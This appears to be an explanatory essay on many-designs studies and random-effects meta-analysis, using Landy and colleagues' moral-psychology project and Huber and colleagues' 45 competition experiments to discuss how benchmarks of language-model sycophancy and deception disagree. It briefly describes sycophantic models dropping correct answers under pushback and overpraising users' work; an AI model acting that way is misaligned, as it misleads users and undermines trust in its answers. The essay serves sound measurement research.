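# Crowdsourced many-designs studies and the measurement of sycophancy, deception and power-seeking in language models

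## Constructs, operationalizations and the measurement of disagreement between studies

In a many-designs study, independent teams each design their own experiment to test the same hypothesis. The two main examples come from psychology and economics. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues gave five research questions to fifteen teams, and a later project included 45 different experiments on competition and moral behavior. Such projects show how much a result depends on who designed the test.

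People who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, want to know whether a model flatters its users, deceives them or seeks power. Nobody can observe these properties directly, so each group builds its own test and reports a number.

Social scientists call an unobservable property of this kind a construct. To study one, a researcher has to choose a concrete task, a manipulation and a scoring rule, which together are called an operationalization. Sycophancy, for example, is roughly a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. One team might ask the model factual questions, object to its correct answers, and count how often it changes them. Another might give the model a bad short story, claim to have written it, and score how warmly the model praises it. Both teams will publish a "sycophancy score",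 but a model could keep its factual answers and still overpraise every story. It could also change a factual answer because its confidence in that answer was low. The story test avoids that problem, but somebody must first decide how bad the story is.

Real benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) differ in much the same way. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes existing sycophancy benchmarks as each pressing "along a different axis". *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of how studies quantify sycophancy, concludes that the studies conceive of it differently, which limits how far they can be compared.

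### Replications, many designs and many analysts

A direct replication repeats a study with the same materials and procedure on new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with different materials or a different procedure. Landy and colleagues illustrate conceptual replication with cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people who notice an inconsistency among their own thoughts feel discomfort and try to reduce it. Three classic experiments tested this theory in very different ways. One induced people to tell the next participant that a boring task was exciting, then measured how they felt about the task. Another had people choose between two attractive appliances, then measured their preferences. A third put people through an unpleasant initiation, then had them rate their interest in the group they had joined.

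A failed conceptual replication is easy to explain away, since the original author can always blame the change of method. Landy and colleagues point out that such failures are therefore likely to stay unpublished. Researchers also tend to pick methods that suit their theory. Those who think moral judgment is intuitive use short, emotive scenarios, while those who think it rests on reasoning use complicated dilemmas that encourage deliberation. Many successful conceptual replications in a literature may therefore be weaker evidence for a theory than they seem.

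The many-designs format addresses both problems. In Landy and colleagues' version, the teams did not see one another's materials or the original method or result. They received each question in a non-directional form (does this affect that?), so that nobody could build an experiment to confirm a particular answer. The organizers randomly assigned participants from one large sample to the designs and committed to publishing every result. Because all the designs draw participants from the same population, any disagreement beyond sampling error must come from the designs.

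A many-analysts study holds the design fixed instead. Independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data, and they differ only in choices such as which cases to exclude and which statistical model to fit. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) treats population, design and analysis as separate sources of variation. For language models, the distinction between design and analysis is unclear because the scoring rule is part of the operationalization, yet a second team can apply a new one to stored transcripts without rerunning the experiment.

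McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that no replication is exact, even a direct one, because studies always differ in "method factors", meaning everything about the implementation that the theory doesn't mention, from the outcome measure to the time of day. On their account, projects that give every laboratory identical materials can reveal only a lower bound on how much an effect varies.

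### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called for two kinds of evidence when checking whether psychological tests measure the same thing. Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of one construct agree, and discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. A test of social intelligence lacks discriminant validity if it correlates as strongly with vocabulary as with other tests of social intelligence, no matter how strong those correlations are.

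They start from the observation that every test is a "trait-method unit", so scores vary partly because of the trait and partly because of how it is measured. One of their examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. When classmates rated one another, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. A word-association test measured the same traits, but its courtesy scores correlated with the classmates' courtesy ratings at only 0.13. The 0.74 therefore mostly reflected how children rate classmates they like or dislike, rather than a link between the two traits.

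To catch this, Campbell and Fiske put several traits, each measured by several methods, into one table of correlations and set four requirements:

- Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- That correlation should exceed the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
- It should also exceed the correlations between different traits that share a method.
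- The pattern of correlations among the traits should look the same whichever method produced it.

The second requirement sounds obvious, but they reported that published tests often failed it. The framework is still in use, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists fitting problems and a lack of agreement on the right model among the reasons researchers don't use its modern statistical versions more.

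The table can also be used for language models. Suppose researchers measure sycophancy and deception, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with free conversations graded by a second model. If the two graded scores correlate strongly with each other, and neither correlates with the multiple-choice score for the same trait, the graded scores reflect the grader more than they reflect sycophancy or deception.

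Campbell and Fiske's 1959 criteria also help in assessing claims of validation. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), language models rated replies to people in personal and work conflicts on six items. The items agreed closely, with Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of such agreement, above 0.92 for every rating model. Campbell and Fiske would call that reliability, meaning agreement between very similar methods, and reserve validity for agreement between very different ones. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a test of discriminant validity in which a chatbot that the researchers had made more sycophantic scored higher than one they had made less so. This is good evidence that the scale detects some difference between the chatbots, but a scale for plain friendliness might pass the same test. To meet the 1959 criteria, scores for sycophancy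 would also have to be distinguishable from scores for friendliness.

### Level, ranking and treatment effect

Two measures of the same construct can disagree about the level of a behavior (how often a model does it), the ranking of models (which does it most), or the effect of a treatment (whether a change to the model or prompt raises or lowers it, and by how much). These are easy to confuse, and measures that agree on one may disagree on another.

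In a hypothetical example, three models abandon 10, 30 and 50 percent of their correct answers under pushback, and they overpraise 40, 60 and 80 percent of bad stories. Each model's praise score is 30 percentage points higher than its pushback score, but the models rank in the same order on both tests. All three then go through the same extra training, which lowers every pushback score by five points and raises every praise score by five. The rankings still match, but the two tests now support opposite conclusions about whether the training reduced sycophancy.

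Levels are probably the most fragile of the three. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites work in which presenting the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy. It also cites a study of safety benchmarks by Gringras in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended phrasing moved scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. Rankings stay the same if such a shift affects every model equally, but often the only way to know whether it does is to measure it.

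Convergent validity, when assessed as a correlation across models, shows only whether two measures rank the models similarly, because a correlation ignores any constant gap between the measures. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.86.

The crowdsourced psychology experiments concern the size and sign of an effect, usually a difference between two experimental conditions. However, two of the five hypotheses that Landy and colleagues tested involve no treatment. One is about whether people report automatic prejudice in themselves, and the other is about a correlation between moral judgment and happiness. Model benchmarks mostly report levels and rankings. The *Five-Level* study above, for example, reports average scores and an ordering for ten models on a single measure. *Don't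 Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a rarer setup. It follows three published sycophancy benchmarks through the stages of one training pipeline, so readers can compare how each stage changes each score. Applying the psychology results to a leaderboard of models therefore changes the question, and may also change the size of the disagreement.

### The random-effects model

Comparing treatment effects across designs requires a common unit, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups). If a model's praise averages 5.2 on a seven-point scale when the user claims to be an expert and 4.8 otherwise, and scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.4.

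Statisticians combine such effects with the random-effects model, which splits the result y_i of design i into three parts:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here μ is the average true effect over the designs that researchers might have chosen, u_i is the difference between the true effect in design i and that average, and e_i is sampling error, which comes from chance in which participants or conversations ended up in the study. In the model, u_i and e_i are normally distributed. The standard deviation of u_i is τ (tau), and that of e_i is the design's standard error. More data shrinks e_i but not u_i.

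Researchers do not sample experimental designs at random. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) describe the population of effects in the classical model as imaginary. Their preferred interpretation requires only a judgment that the true effects are similar but not identical, with no prior knowledge to indicate which is larger.

In an invented example, four teams test whether a model becomes more sycophantic when the user claims expertise. Their designs yield effects of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to about 800 conversations per condition. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that the standard way to average effects is to weight each one by one over its squared standard error. These four have equal weights, so their mean is 0.15.

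If all four designs shared one true effect, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.10 to 0.20. That interval contains none of the four results (0.1 falls just outside it), even though it looks like a precise positive finding. The third team, working alone, would have reported a highly significant negative effect.

Cochran's Q measures the misfit. For each design, take the distance from the mean, square it, and divide by the squared standard error:

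Q = Σ (y_i − mean)² / SE_i²

The four terms are 25, 1, 49 and 9, so Q = 84. If the results of k designs differed only through sampling error, Q should be about k − 1, which is 3 here.

I² turns the excess into a share, the part of the variation in observed effects that is due to heterogeneity and not to sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 81/84, or about 96%

By the usual rule of thumb, 75% already counts as high. The same excess gives an estimate of τ. With w_i for the weights (each 1/0.05² = 400), the simplest estimator is

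τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i) = 81/1200 = 0.0675

and τ is about 0.26. When the variation comes from the designs, as it does here, τ² is the design heterogeneity. Unlike I², τ is in the units of the effect itself, so a reader can set it beside the mean: true effects typically stray from 0.15 by 0.26 in either direction. Taken at face value, the model puts about 28% of possible designs below zero.

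I² and τ measure different things, and people often confuse them. Suppose each team quadruples its sample, which halves the standard errors to 0.025, and gets the same four effects. The designs disagree exactly as much as before, but Q rises to 336 and I² to about 99%, while τ barely changes, from 0.260 to 0.263. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed the same thing by artificially enlarging the trials in a real meta-analysis. I² climbed to nearly 100%, while the estimate of τ² stayed the same on average. In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, Higgins, who helped to invent the index, and López-López (2025) call I² a measure of inconsistency, roughly how little the studies' confidence intervals overlap, and warn against reading it as an amount of heterogeneity.

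McShane and colleagues compare a median I² of 71% across 705 published psychology meta-analyses, whose studies used many different methods, with an average of 40% for the effects that replicated in the Many Labs project, where 36 laboratories used identical materials. The gap is consistent with varied methods producing varied effects. Differences in study size could also contribute, and I² alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

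The most practical summary is the range to expect from a fifth design. If μ and τ were known exactly and the fifth team had the original standard error of 0.05, its result (true effect plus sampling error) would fall within 1.96 × √(0.0675 + 0.0025) of the mean in 95% of cases. That range is roughly −0.37 to 0.67, from a moderate reduction in sycophancy to a fairly large increase.

Even this is too optimistic, because four designs are too few to estimate μ or τ precisely. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes 14 studies and estimates τ at 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.49. The prediction interval that Higgins and colleagues proposed accounts for some of this uncertainty. It adds the uncertainty in the mean and replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees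 of freedom, which is 4.30 for four designs. In the invented example, this gives an interval of about −1.10 to 1.40 for the true effect in a new design, which is too wide to rule out much. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) shows with simulations that even these intervals are erratic when there are few studies. Many cover nearly all of the true effects and some cover far too few, so the 95% coverage holds only as an average over many meta-analyses, if it holds at all.

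With 45 designs and the same mean, τ and standard errors, the multiplier falls to 2.02 and the interval for a new true effect narrows to about −0.38 to 0.68. Nearly all of the remaining width comes from τ, and adding more designs would not remove it.

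## Five hypotheses tested with 64 sets of study materials

Landy and colleagues needed hypotheses whose answers the design teams could not look up. They emailed researchers who study moral judgment and asked for effects that had some initial evidence behind them but that nobody had published. They ended up with five:

- *Automatic prejudice*: when asked directly, people report having automatic negative associations with members of negatively stereotyped groups.
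- *Extreme offers*: people place less trust in a negotiator who opens with an extreme offer than in one who opens with a moderate offer.
- *Needless work*: people think better of someone's moral character if that person keeps working without needing the money.
- *League versus law*: people object to performance-enhancing drugs in sport partly because the drugs are against the rules, and a ban by the league counts for more than a ban by the law.
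- *Duty and happiness*: people whose moral judgments follow rules and duties (deontological judgments) are happier than people whose judgments follow outcomes (utilitarian judgments).

The fifteen teams had one to five people each, ranging from graduate students to full professors. They worked blind from neutral questions, such as whether people place more, less or the same trust in negotiators who make extreme opening offers. The blinding was probably weaker in some cases, because Landy, Jia and Ding both helped run the project and designed materials, and four teams included someone who had developed the original study for at least one hypothesis.

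The project had 64 sets of materials, including those from the original studies, with 12 for league versus law and 13 for each of the other hypotheses. In the first round, 7,500 people in the United States took the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person completed one randomly chosen set of materials per hypothesis, in random order, so an average of 550 to 600 people answered each set. When a sample of that size is split between two groups, chance alone moves d by up to about 0.17 in either direction in 95% of cases. Landy and colleagues then ran all 64 sets again on 7,500 people from PureProfile, a survey company. As far as they knew, nobody had repeated an entire project of this kind before.

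### Opposite answers to the same question

The project's *Supplements* (2019) reproduce the materials. Two sensible designs can give opposite answers, as they did for the prejudice hypothesis. Most designs for that hypothesis had a single group of participants, and in those d is the distance between the average answer and a fixed reference point, divided by the standard deviation.

Jay Van Bavel's team at New York University asked participants a single question, which was how much they agreed that, whatever their conscious beliefs about equality, they have automatic negative associations with stigmatized groups. The average rating was well below the neutral midpoint of the five-point scale (d = −0.69), so on the whole people denied having such associations.

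Adam Hahn and Simone Dohle, of the University of Cologne, had participants rate their first reactions to six groups, from more negative to more positive, instead of asking for an admission. They first explained that automatic associations can conflict with conscious beliefs, and gave the example of someone who knows that a fashion model's body is an unhealthy ideal but still finds it beautiful. They then took the difference between the ratings for minorities and those for White or straight people. The average difference favored the majority groups, and d was 0.42 in the direction of the original finding. Both results changed little in the second round, at −0.66 and 0.41.

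This disagreement arises partly because the two designs define zero differently. In Van Bavel's design, zero means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the statement, while in Hahn and Dohle's it means rating majority and minority groups alike. Someone who feels positive about everyone, but slightly more positive about White people, therefore counts as support for the hypothesis in Hahn and Dohle's design, yet could honestly disagree with Van Bavel's statement.

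Michael Hall and Walter Sowden used supporters of the opposing political party as the stereotyped group. Strong Democrats and Republicans read about a man who had voted for the other side's presidential candidate, then picked the emoji that best matched their first reaction. Politically neutral participants did the same as a comparison group. This design gave the largest positive effect for the hypothesis (d = 0.79 in the second round). But it is doubtful whether it tests the same thing as the other designs, since strong partisans may fully endorse the dislike they express with the emoji.

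The needless-work designs are easier to compare. Nearly all of them compare two separate groups, and an effect size of zero always means that continuing to work made no difference to the moral judgment. Van Bavel's team described John (or Julia, in half the cases), who comes into a large sum of money and could stop working. Participants viewed this person much more favorably for continuing to work than for stopping (d = 0.90). Miaolei Jia and Isabel Ding described Mr. Smith, who is 65 and has enough savings, pension and insurance for the rest of his life. Participants found his character slightly *less* praiseworthy when he kept working (d = −0.23).

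Age is an obvious possible explanation, because people don't generally expect a 65-year-old with a good pension to keep working. But the outcome questions also differed. Van Bavel's team asked how participants viewed the person "given this decision", while Jia and Ding asked how praiseworthy Mr. Smith's moral character was. The two designs differ in too many ways to tell which choice mattered.

The choice of comparison may explain more. In eight of the thirteen needless-work designs, the other person stops working. In the remaining five, the other person also works but, roughly speaking, needs the money. One of these five compares Paul on a salary of $500,000 with Paul on $50,000, and it found no difference. A simple average of the effects listed in the *Supplements* gives 0.44 for the eight designs and 0.17 for the five in the first round, and 0.35 and 0.07 in the second. Sorting designs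 after seeing their results can only suggest an explanation, and effects among the eight still range from −0.23 to 0.90. Still, the neutral question was about the effect of working without financial need and did not specify a comparison, so both kinds of design fit it.

### Average effects and reversals

Landy and colleagues combined the effects for each hypothesis with the random-effects model. Positive numbers are effects in the same direction as the original finding. In the table, τ is the square root of their published τ², and the last column shows how much of the variation between designs they attribute to chance.

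| Hypothesis | Mean effect, first round (95% interval) | Mean effect, second round (95% interval) | τ, first and second round | Share due to chance, first and second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic prejudice | d = 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.37) | d = −0.07 (−0.33 to 0.19) | 0.53, 0.48 | 1%, 1% |
| Extreme offers | d = 1.04 (0.61 to 1.47) | d = 0.60 (0.32 to 0.88) | 0.78, 0.51 | 2%, 3% |
| Needless work | d = 0.33 (0.17 to 0.50) | d = 0.24 (0.11 to 0.38) | 0.30, 0.22 | 6%, 9% |
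| League versus law | d = 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.20) | d = 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12) | 0.20, 0.14 | 12%, 22% |
| Duty and happiness | r = 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | r = 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.09) | about 0.1 in both | 24%, 14% |

The hypotheses about extreme offers and needless work were supported in both rounds, while those about automatic prejudice and league versus law were supported in neither. The happiness correlation was tiny and significant only in the first round. Landy and colleagues pooled both rounds and found a correlation of 0.04 (p = 0.026). That p-value overstates the evidence for the hypothesis, because the pooled analysis treats 13 designs run twice as 26 separate designs. A Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against the happiness hypothesis, and the researchers who had proposed it agreed that the project did not support it.

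The three unsupported hypotheses failed in different ways. Most designs testing duty and happiness gave small correlations. For automatic prejudice, large effects in opposite directions cancel out, so the average is close to zero. A reader who saw only the two averages would probably conclude that question wording hardly matters when people report on their own prejudice.

Designs can agree on the direction of an effect and still have a large τ. Extreme offers have the largest τ in the table, but every first-round design gave a positive effect, from 0.06 to 2.41. The designs differed in how extreme the offer was, among other things. In the scenario from Van Bavel's team, where d was 0.45, a seller asks either $130,000 or $110,000 for a product worth about $100,000 (a mirrored version has a buyer offering $70,000 or $90,000). In the original study, where d was 1.23, a phone salesman's extreme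 offer was worth no points to the participant, while his moderate offer was worth 480. Almost any of these designs could have been used to test whether extreme offers reduce trust, but none could establish by how much.

For needless work, the mean effect and τ are about the same size, so under the random-effects model about one in seven possible designs would have a true effect below zero.

How many hypotheses produced significant effects in both directions depends on how one counts. In the published abstract, Landy and colleagues put the number at four of five. In the body of the article they specify four in the first round and three in the second. However, the table of significance tests in the *Supplements* shows three in each round:

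- In the first round, the three were automatic prejudice, needless work and league versus law.
- In the second round, they were automatic prejudice, league versus law, and duty and happiness.

A conference poster by Landy and colleagues has the same first-round counts as the table. Four hypotheses produced significant results in opposite directions in at least one round, but only two, automatic prejudice and league versus law, did so in both. Jia and Ding's reversal on needless work shrank to −0.05 with the new participants. "Four of five" is therefore accurate across the whole project, but about half of that count depends on results that did not last.

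The league-versus-law designs produced effects from −0.37 to 0.26 in the second round, the narrowest range for any hypothesis in either round. Hahn and Dohle's design had the lowest effect and Van Bavel's the highest, as in the first round, when their effects were −0.45 and 0.34. So even here, a team's choice of materials could determine whether it reported that people care more about the league or more about the law.

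### The same materials with new participants

The second round shows that these differences were mostly real properties of the materials. Across all 64 sets, effects in the two rounds correlated at 0.92. Large differences between hypotheses raise that figure somewhat, since extreme-offer effects were big and happiness effects were small in both rounds. Within each hypothesis, the correlation calculated from the effects in the *Supplements* ranges from about 0.62 for duty and happiness to 0.97 for extreme offers. Some of that gap is expected, because the happiness designs differed less to begin with and chance therefore had more influence on their order.

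Individual results varied more between rounds than a correlation of 0.92 suggests. Landy and colleagues report that 51 of the 64 effects had the same direction in both rounds. Of the 44 effects that were significant in the first round, 13 were not significant in the second, while 6 of the 20 non-significant effects became significant. Effects also tended to shrink, with 21 significantly smaller in the second round and only one significantly larger. This surprised the researchers, who had expected smaller effects in the first round because it used Mechanical Turk, the cheaper source of participants. They suspect a difference between the two groups of respondents but could not identify it.

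With the original materials, all five findings were significant in the first round. In the second, the prejudice and happiness findings were in the expected direction but not significant. The poster lists all five as replicated in both rounds, which overstates the second-round results. All five were significant again when the two rounds were combined.

Direct replication, with two samples of several hundred people each, would therefore have confirmed all five findings. But three of the five lacked support when other people designed the test. The averages in the table include the original studies, and in these three cases the original study scored above the first-round average for its hypothesis. Excluding the original studies would make the three hypotheses look slightly weaker.

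Landy and colleagues suggest a reason for the automatic prejudice result. The original questionnaire had two items, one about having prejudiced feelings that one can't prevent and one about stereotypical thoughts that come to mind unintentionally. Both are easy to agree with because they contain softening phrases ("I sometimes" and "at times") and combine the prejudice with an excuse for it. People do tend to agree with those two sentences, but the finding did not extend to the broader claim that the sentences were meant to test.

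Landy, Walco and Bartels, who had proposed the league-versus-law hypothesis, ran further studies of their own after the project began. They found that bans by the league and by the law contribute to disapproval to similar degrees. This finding matches the crowdsourced average and contradicts their original result, even though that result replicated.

### Population, skill and quality as explanations

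When two studies of the same hypothesis disagree, a difference between their participants is usually a possible explanation. Random assignment rules out most such differences here, but some teams excluded participants from their analyses. Hahn and Dohle left non-White participants out of their racial measure. Benoît Monin and Jesse Reynolds, who asked about attitudes to obese people, excluded obese participants, and Hall and Sowden dropped anyone with a weak party affiliation. These exclusions are part of the designs and make sense for the question, but some of the variation in the prejudice results may come from who was in the analysis.

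Another possibility is that some teams were better at designing studies. The psychologist Roy Baumeister suggested in 2016 that certain researchers have a "flair" for obtaining the effects they predict. To test this, Landy and colleagues calculated intraclass correlations, which measure how much the effects within a group resemble one another. A value of 1 means the effects are identical, and a value near zero means they are no more alike than effects from different groups. The correlation was 0.40 when effects were grouped by hypothesis and −0.13 (95% interval from −0.23 to 0.09) when they were grouped by team. The negative value means that effects from the same team differed from each other more than the teams differed on average.

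In the first round, for example, Van Bavel's team had the lowest effect of any team for automatic prejudice and the highest for both needless work and league versus law. Its effect for extreme offers was well below average.

The result is fairly strong evidence against a general talent for producing large effects, but weaker evidence against talent within a single field. When Landy and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the three moral psychology hypotheses, the team correlation was −0.10 in the first round and 0.09 in the second, but the intervals reached up to 0.32 and 0.50. The blinding also makes the project less informative about Baumeister's idea of flair, though it helps make the project informative about designs. If flair is the ability to build a study that brings out an effect one believes in, a team that doesn't know which effect to look for has no chance to use it.

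Poor designs could also produce scattered results. Independent researchers rated each set of materials from 0 (not at all informative) to 10 (extremely informative). Sets with higher ratings tended to give larger effects in the predicted direction (a correlation of 0.31), so careless materials might have hidden some true effects. But when Landy and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 18 sets rated below 5 on average, the results for all five hypotheses were similar. Ratings were only weakly correlated with the size of an effect regardless of its direction (0.20, not significant).

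The people who rated the designs also predicted each study's result in the same survey, which weakens the ratings as evidence. Someone who expects a design to confirm the hypothesis may well rate it as a better test, and that alone would produce some of the 0.31. Nobody had an outside standard for which designs were valid. The ratings do show that the disagreement remains among designs that other researchers considered reasonable, which are the designs reviewers would normally accept.

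After accounting for both hypothesis and team, Landy and colleagues still estimated τ² at 0.24 in the first round. This makes τ about 0.49, which is larger than the average effect for four of the five hypotheses. The remaining variation must come from the scenario, wording, comparison and scale that each team chose for each hypothesis.

### What other researchers could predict

Running many designs would be less necessary if experts could predict each design's results. Landy and colleagues recruited 141 researchers to read all 64 sets of materials. For each set, they predicted the effect size and the probability of a significant result in the original direction. A random half could earn up to $60 for accuracy, but this did not affect how accurate they were.

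The forecasters' average predictions of effect sizes correlated at 0.71 with the observed effect sizes. The mean predicted effect size was 0.25, close to the observed mean of 0.31. Average predictions of significance correlated at 0.59 with the observed results. More senior academics predicted significance somewhat better, but not effect sizes, and the number of papers a forecaster had published made no difference to accuracy.

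Much of this accuracy came from telling the hypotheses apart. To separate this skill from the ability to tell apart designs for the same hypothesis, Landy and colleagues ran regressions on the individual forecasts. Among designs by the same team for different hypotheses, a forecast higher by 1 went with an observed effect higher by 0.23 on average. Among designs for the same hypothesis, the figure was only 0.10 (p = 0.031). Perfect forecasts would give 1 in both cases. As Landy and colleagues note, noise in individual guesses lowers both figures, so the figures understate what the forecasters knew. The researchers conclude that scientists have "some fine-grained sensitivity" to design choices, and the evidence supports a limited sensitivity of this kind.

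The forecasters also greatly underestimated how much the designs would differ. Their average predictions had a standard deviation of 0.10, while the observed effects had one of 0.56. When the forecasters expected one design to beat another by 0.1, the actual difference was typically about 0.4. They could put the designs in a rough order, but very few of their average predictions can have been negative, given the mean of 0.25 and the small spread. In the first round, 14 of the 64 observed effects were negative.

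### Limits and cost

Several features of the project probably made the designs more alike. Every study had to run online in five minutes or less, use a self-reported outcome, and have a simple comparison or a correlation as its main test. Laboratory experiments that run for an hour and measure behavior involve many more choices, and Landy and colleagues expect that the results of such experiments could vary even more. They also recruited the teams through their own professional networks, so the designers may have shared assumptions that a broader group would not.

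Other limits could raise or lower the estimates. Because each team wrote its own outcome questions, only standardized effects can be compared across designs. A standardized effect depends on how much people's answers vary, so two designs that shift opinion equally can differ in d because one uses a noisier scale. Landy and colleagues suggest future projects could fix the outcome measure and let teams vary only the manipulation. That would make comparisons cleaner, but it would remove one of the choices whose influence the project was meant to reveal.

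Five hypotheses are also too few to generalize from. Landy and colleagues warn against concluding that only 40% of directly replicable findings would hold up under new designs. They also could not determine why some hypotheses are more sensitive to design than others. They suspect that vagueness contributes, since each team fills the gaps in a loosely specified idea with its own assumptions, and they recommend developing the theory in more detail before testing it.

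The method takes a lot of work for what it delivers. With 64 sets of materials, the project could instead have run a first test of 64 different ideas, and Landy and colleagues accept that small teams are more efficient for that purpose. They think crowdsourced designs are most worthwhile for theoretically important findings that are already well established with one method, when many people care whether the finding depends on that method. They would also consider crowdsourced designs for predictions with practical or policy consequences.

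## Forty-five experiments on competition and moral behavior

Landy and colleagues tested five hypotheses with about a dozen designs each. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) instead had 45 teams test a single question, whether competition affects moral behavior.

People have argued for centuries about whether competition affects moral behavior. Adam Smith thought markets had a civilizing effect, while Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected them to alienate people and encourage vices such as dishonesty. In 2013 the economists Falk and Szech tested the question in a laboratory. More of their participants gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later experiments left the question open. Their results disagreed, and it was hard to say why because they differed in design, participants and analysis.

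Huber and colleagues advertised for teams on mailing lists and social media. Teams could have one or two members. At least one member had to have a PhD in economics, psychology or a related field, and at least one had to have written an experimental paper. The organizers invited 102 teams, and 95 submitted a design. The organizers had room for only 50, which they drew at random with a script they had registered in advance. Four of these teams never delivered working software, and one design could not be run on Prolific, the website that supplied the paid participants. That left 45 designs by 86 researchers, three quarters of whom were at European institutions.

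The random-effects model assumes that the designs were sampled from a population. Here, that population was the 95 submissions from which the designs were randomly drawn, although all the submissions came from volunteers who had accepted the project's rules.

The rules followed the conventions of experimental economics. Each experiment had to compare one competition condition with one control condition, use different people in each, take no more than 15 minutes, pay participants real money and deceive no one. Landy and colleagues had relied on self-reported answers, whereas in the three designs described below, participants' choices cost or earned them money.

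The organizers collected all the data over ten weekdays in January 2022. They randomly assigned participants to the 90 conditions in batches of four, so that people in group games did not have to wait long for partners. 18,123 people finished, or about 400 per design. Participants in different designs did not differ systematically in age, gender, employment, first language or country.

### Puzzles, sliders and medals

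Each team had to decide what would count as competition and what would count as moral behavior, and the answers were far apart.

In one design, participants had five minutes to solve as many matrix puzzles as they could, and then reported their own scores. Everyone earned £0.10 for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. In the competition condition, they earned another £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen participant. The team measured moral behavior as the difference between claimed and actual scores. Lying helps participants win the bonus, which is worth as much as seven puzzles, so lying pays better than in the control condition. A critic could therefore say that the design tests whether people lie more for more money.

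Another team had participants position sliders at their midpoints. In the competition condition, the person in each group of 25 who completed the most sliders won £10, while participants in the control condition had no prize to win. Everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity, and the donation was the measure of moral behavior. The competition was already over, so keeping the money could not help anyone win it.

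A third design had no prize money. Participants in groups of four spent five minutes encoding words as numbers. In the competition condition they received symbolic medals according to their rank in the group, and in the control condition they learned nothing about their performance. Each person then received 100 Taler (an experimental currency, worth £0.75 in total) and could pay one Taler to raise or lower the other members' holdings by up to 30 Taler. The average transfer to the others was the measure of moral behavior.

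Any of these could support a paper on whether competition erodes morality. But someone who inflates a puzzle score may still be generous to a charity, and losing a £10 prize is different from missing out on a medal.

Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four fit none of these categories. Winning the competition paid money in 35 designs, and in 26 the moral choice affected a participant's chance of winning.

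### Two ways to analyze the experiments

Huber and colleagues analyzed every experiment twice. Analysis A followed the plan each team had registered before data collection. The plan had to use a linear regression with moral behavior as the outcome and an indicator for the competition condition, but teams could add control variables or exclude participants.

Analysis B used the same regression with no control variables or exclusions. It treated each participant as one observation and used robust standard errors, which allow for unequal variation in the two conditions. According to the project's website, #ManyDesigns' *Competition and Moral Behavior*, the organizers planned to settle this standardized analysis after the teams had submitted their designs but before collecting any data, which would prevent them from tailoring it to the results.

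Without analysis B, it would be harder to tell why results differ between experiments. If one team excludes everyone who misunderstood the instructions and another keeps them, their results could differ even if the two experiments were identical. With participants assigned at random and the analysis fixed, any variation beyond sampling error must come from the designs, which include the scoring rule and any quirks of the software that each team wrote and hosted.

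Huber and colleagues converted all results to Cohen's d, with negative values meaning less moral behavior under competition. The average effect was −0.085 in analysis A (p = 0.008) and −0.086 in analysis B (95% interval from −0.144 to −0.027, p = 0.004). They had committed to calling a result significant only below p = 0.005 and "suggestive" below 0.05, so the first estimate was labeled suggestive and the second significant, although the two are nearly identical. Both effects are less than half the size of the conventional benchmark for a small effect, 0.2.

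Effect sizes varied across the designs much more than chance would explain. In analysis B, Cochran's Q was 161.5, when sampling error alone would give about 44. I² is therefore (161.5 − 44)/161.5, or 72.8%, and τ was 0.169, with a 95% interval from 0.140 to 0.254. Analysis A gave an I² of 75.7% and a τ of 0.185. (Huber and colleagues swap the two I² values in slides from August 2023.) Most of the variation therefore remained when every team's data was analyzed the same way.

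Because τ is about twice the average effect, the model implies that competition would make people behave *more* morally in roughly 30% of possible designs.

In analysis B, only nine of the 45 designs had an effect with p below 0.05, seven of them negative and two positive. If every design shared a true effect of −0.086, with standard errors of about 0.108, five or six significantly negative results would be expected, so seven would not be surprising. But the chance of even one significantly positive result would be only about one in eight, and the project had two.

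The random-effects model doesn't fit these counts perfectly either. A normal distribution with this mean and τ predicts about 15 significant results, compared with the nine observed. The gap could be due to chance, or a few designs with extreme results could account for much of τ. In the second case, the results of a typical pair of designs differ less than you would expect from a τ of 0.169.

### What a single design can show

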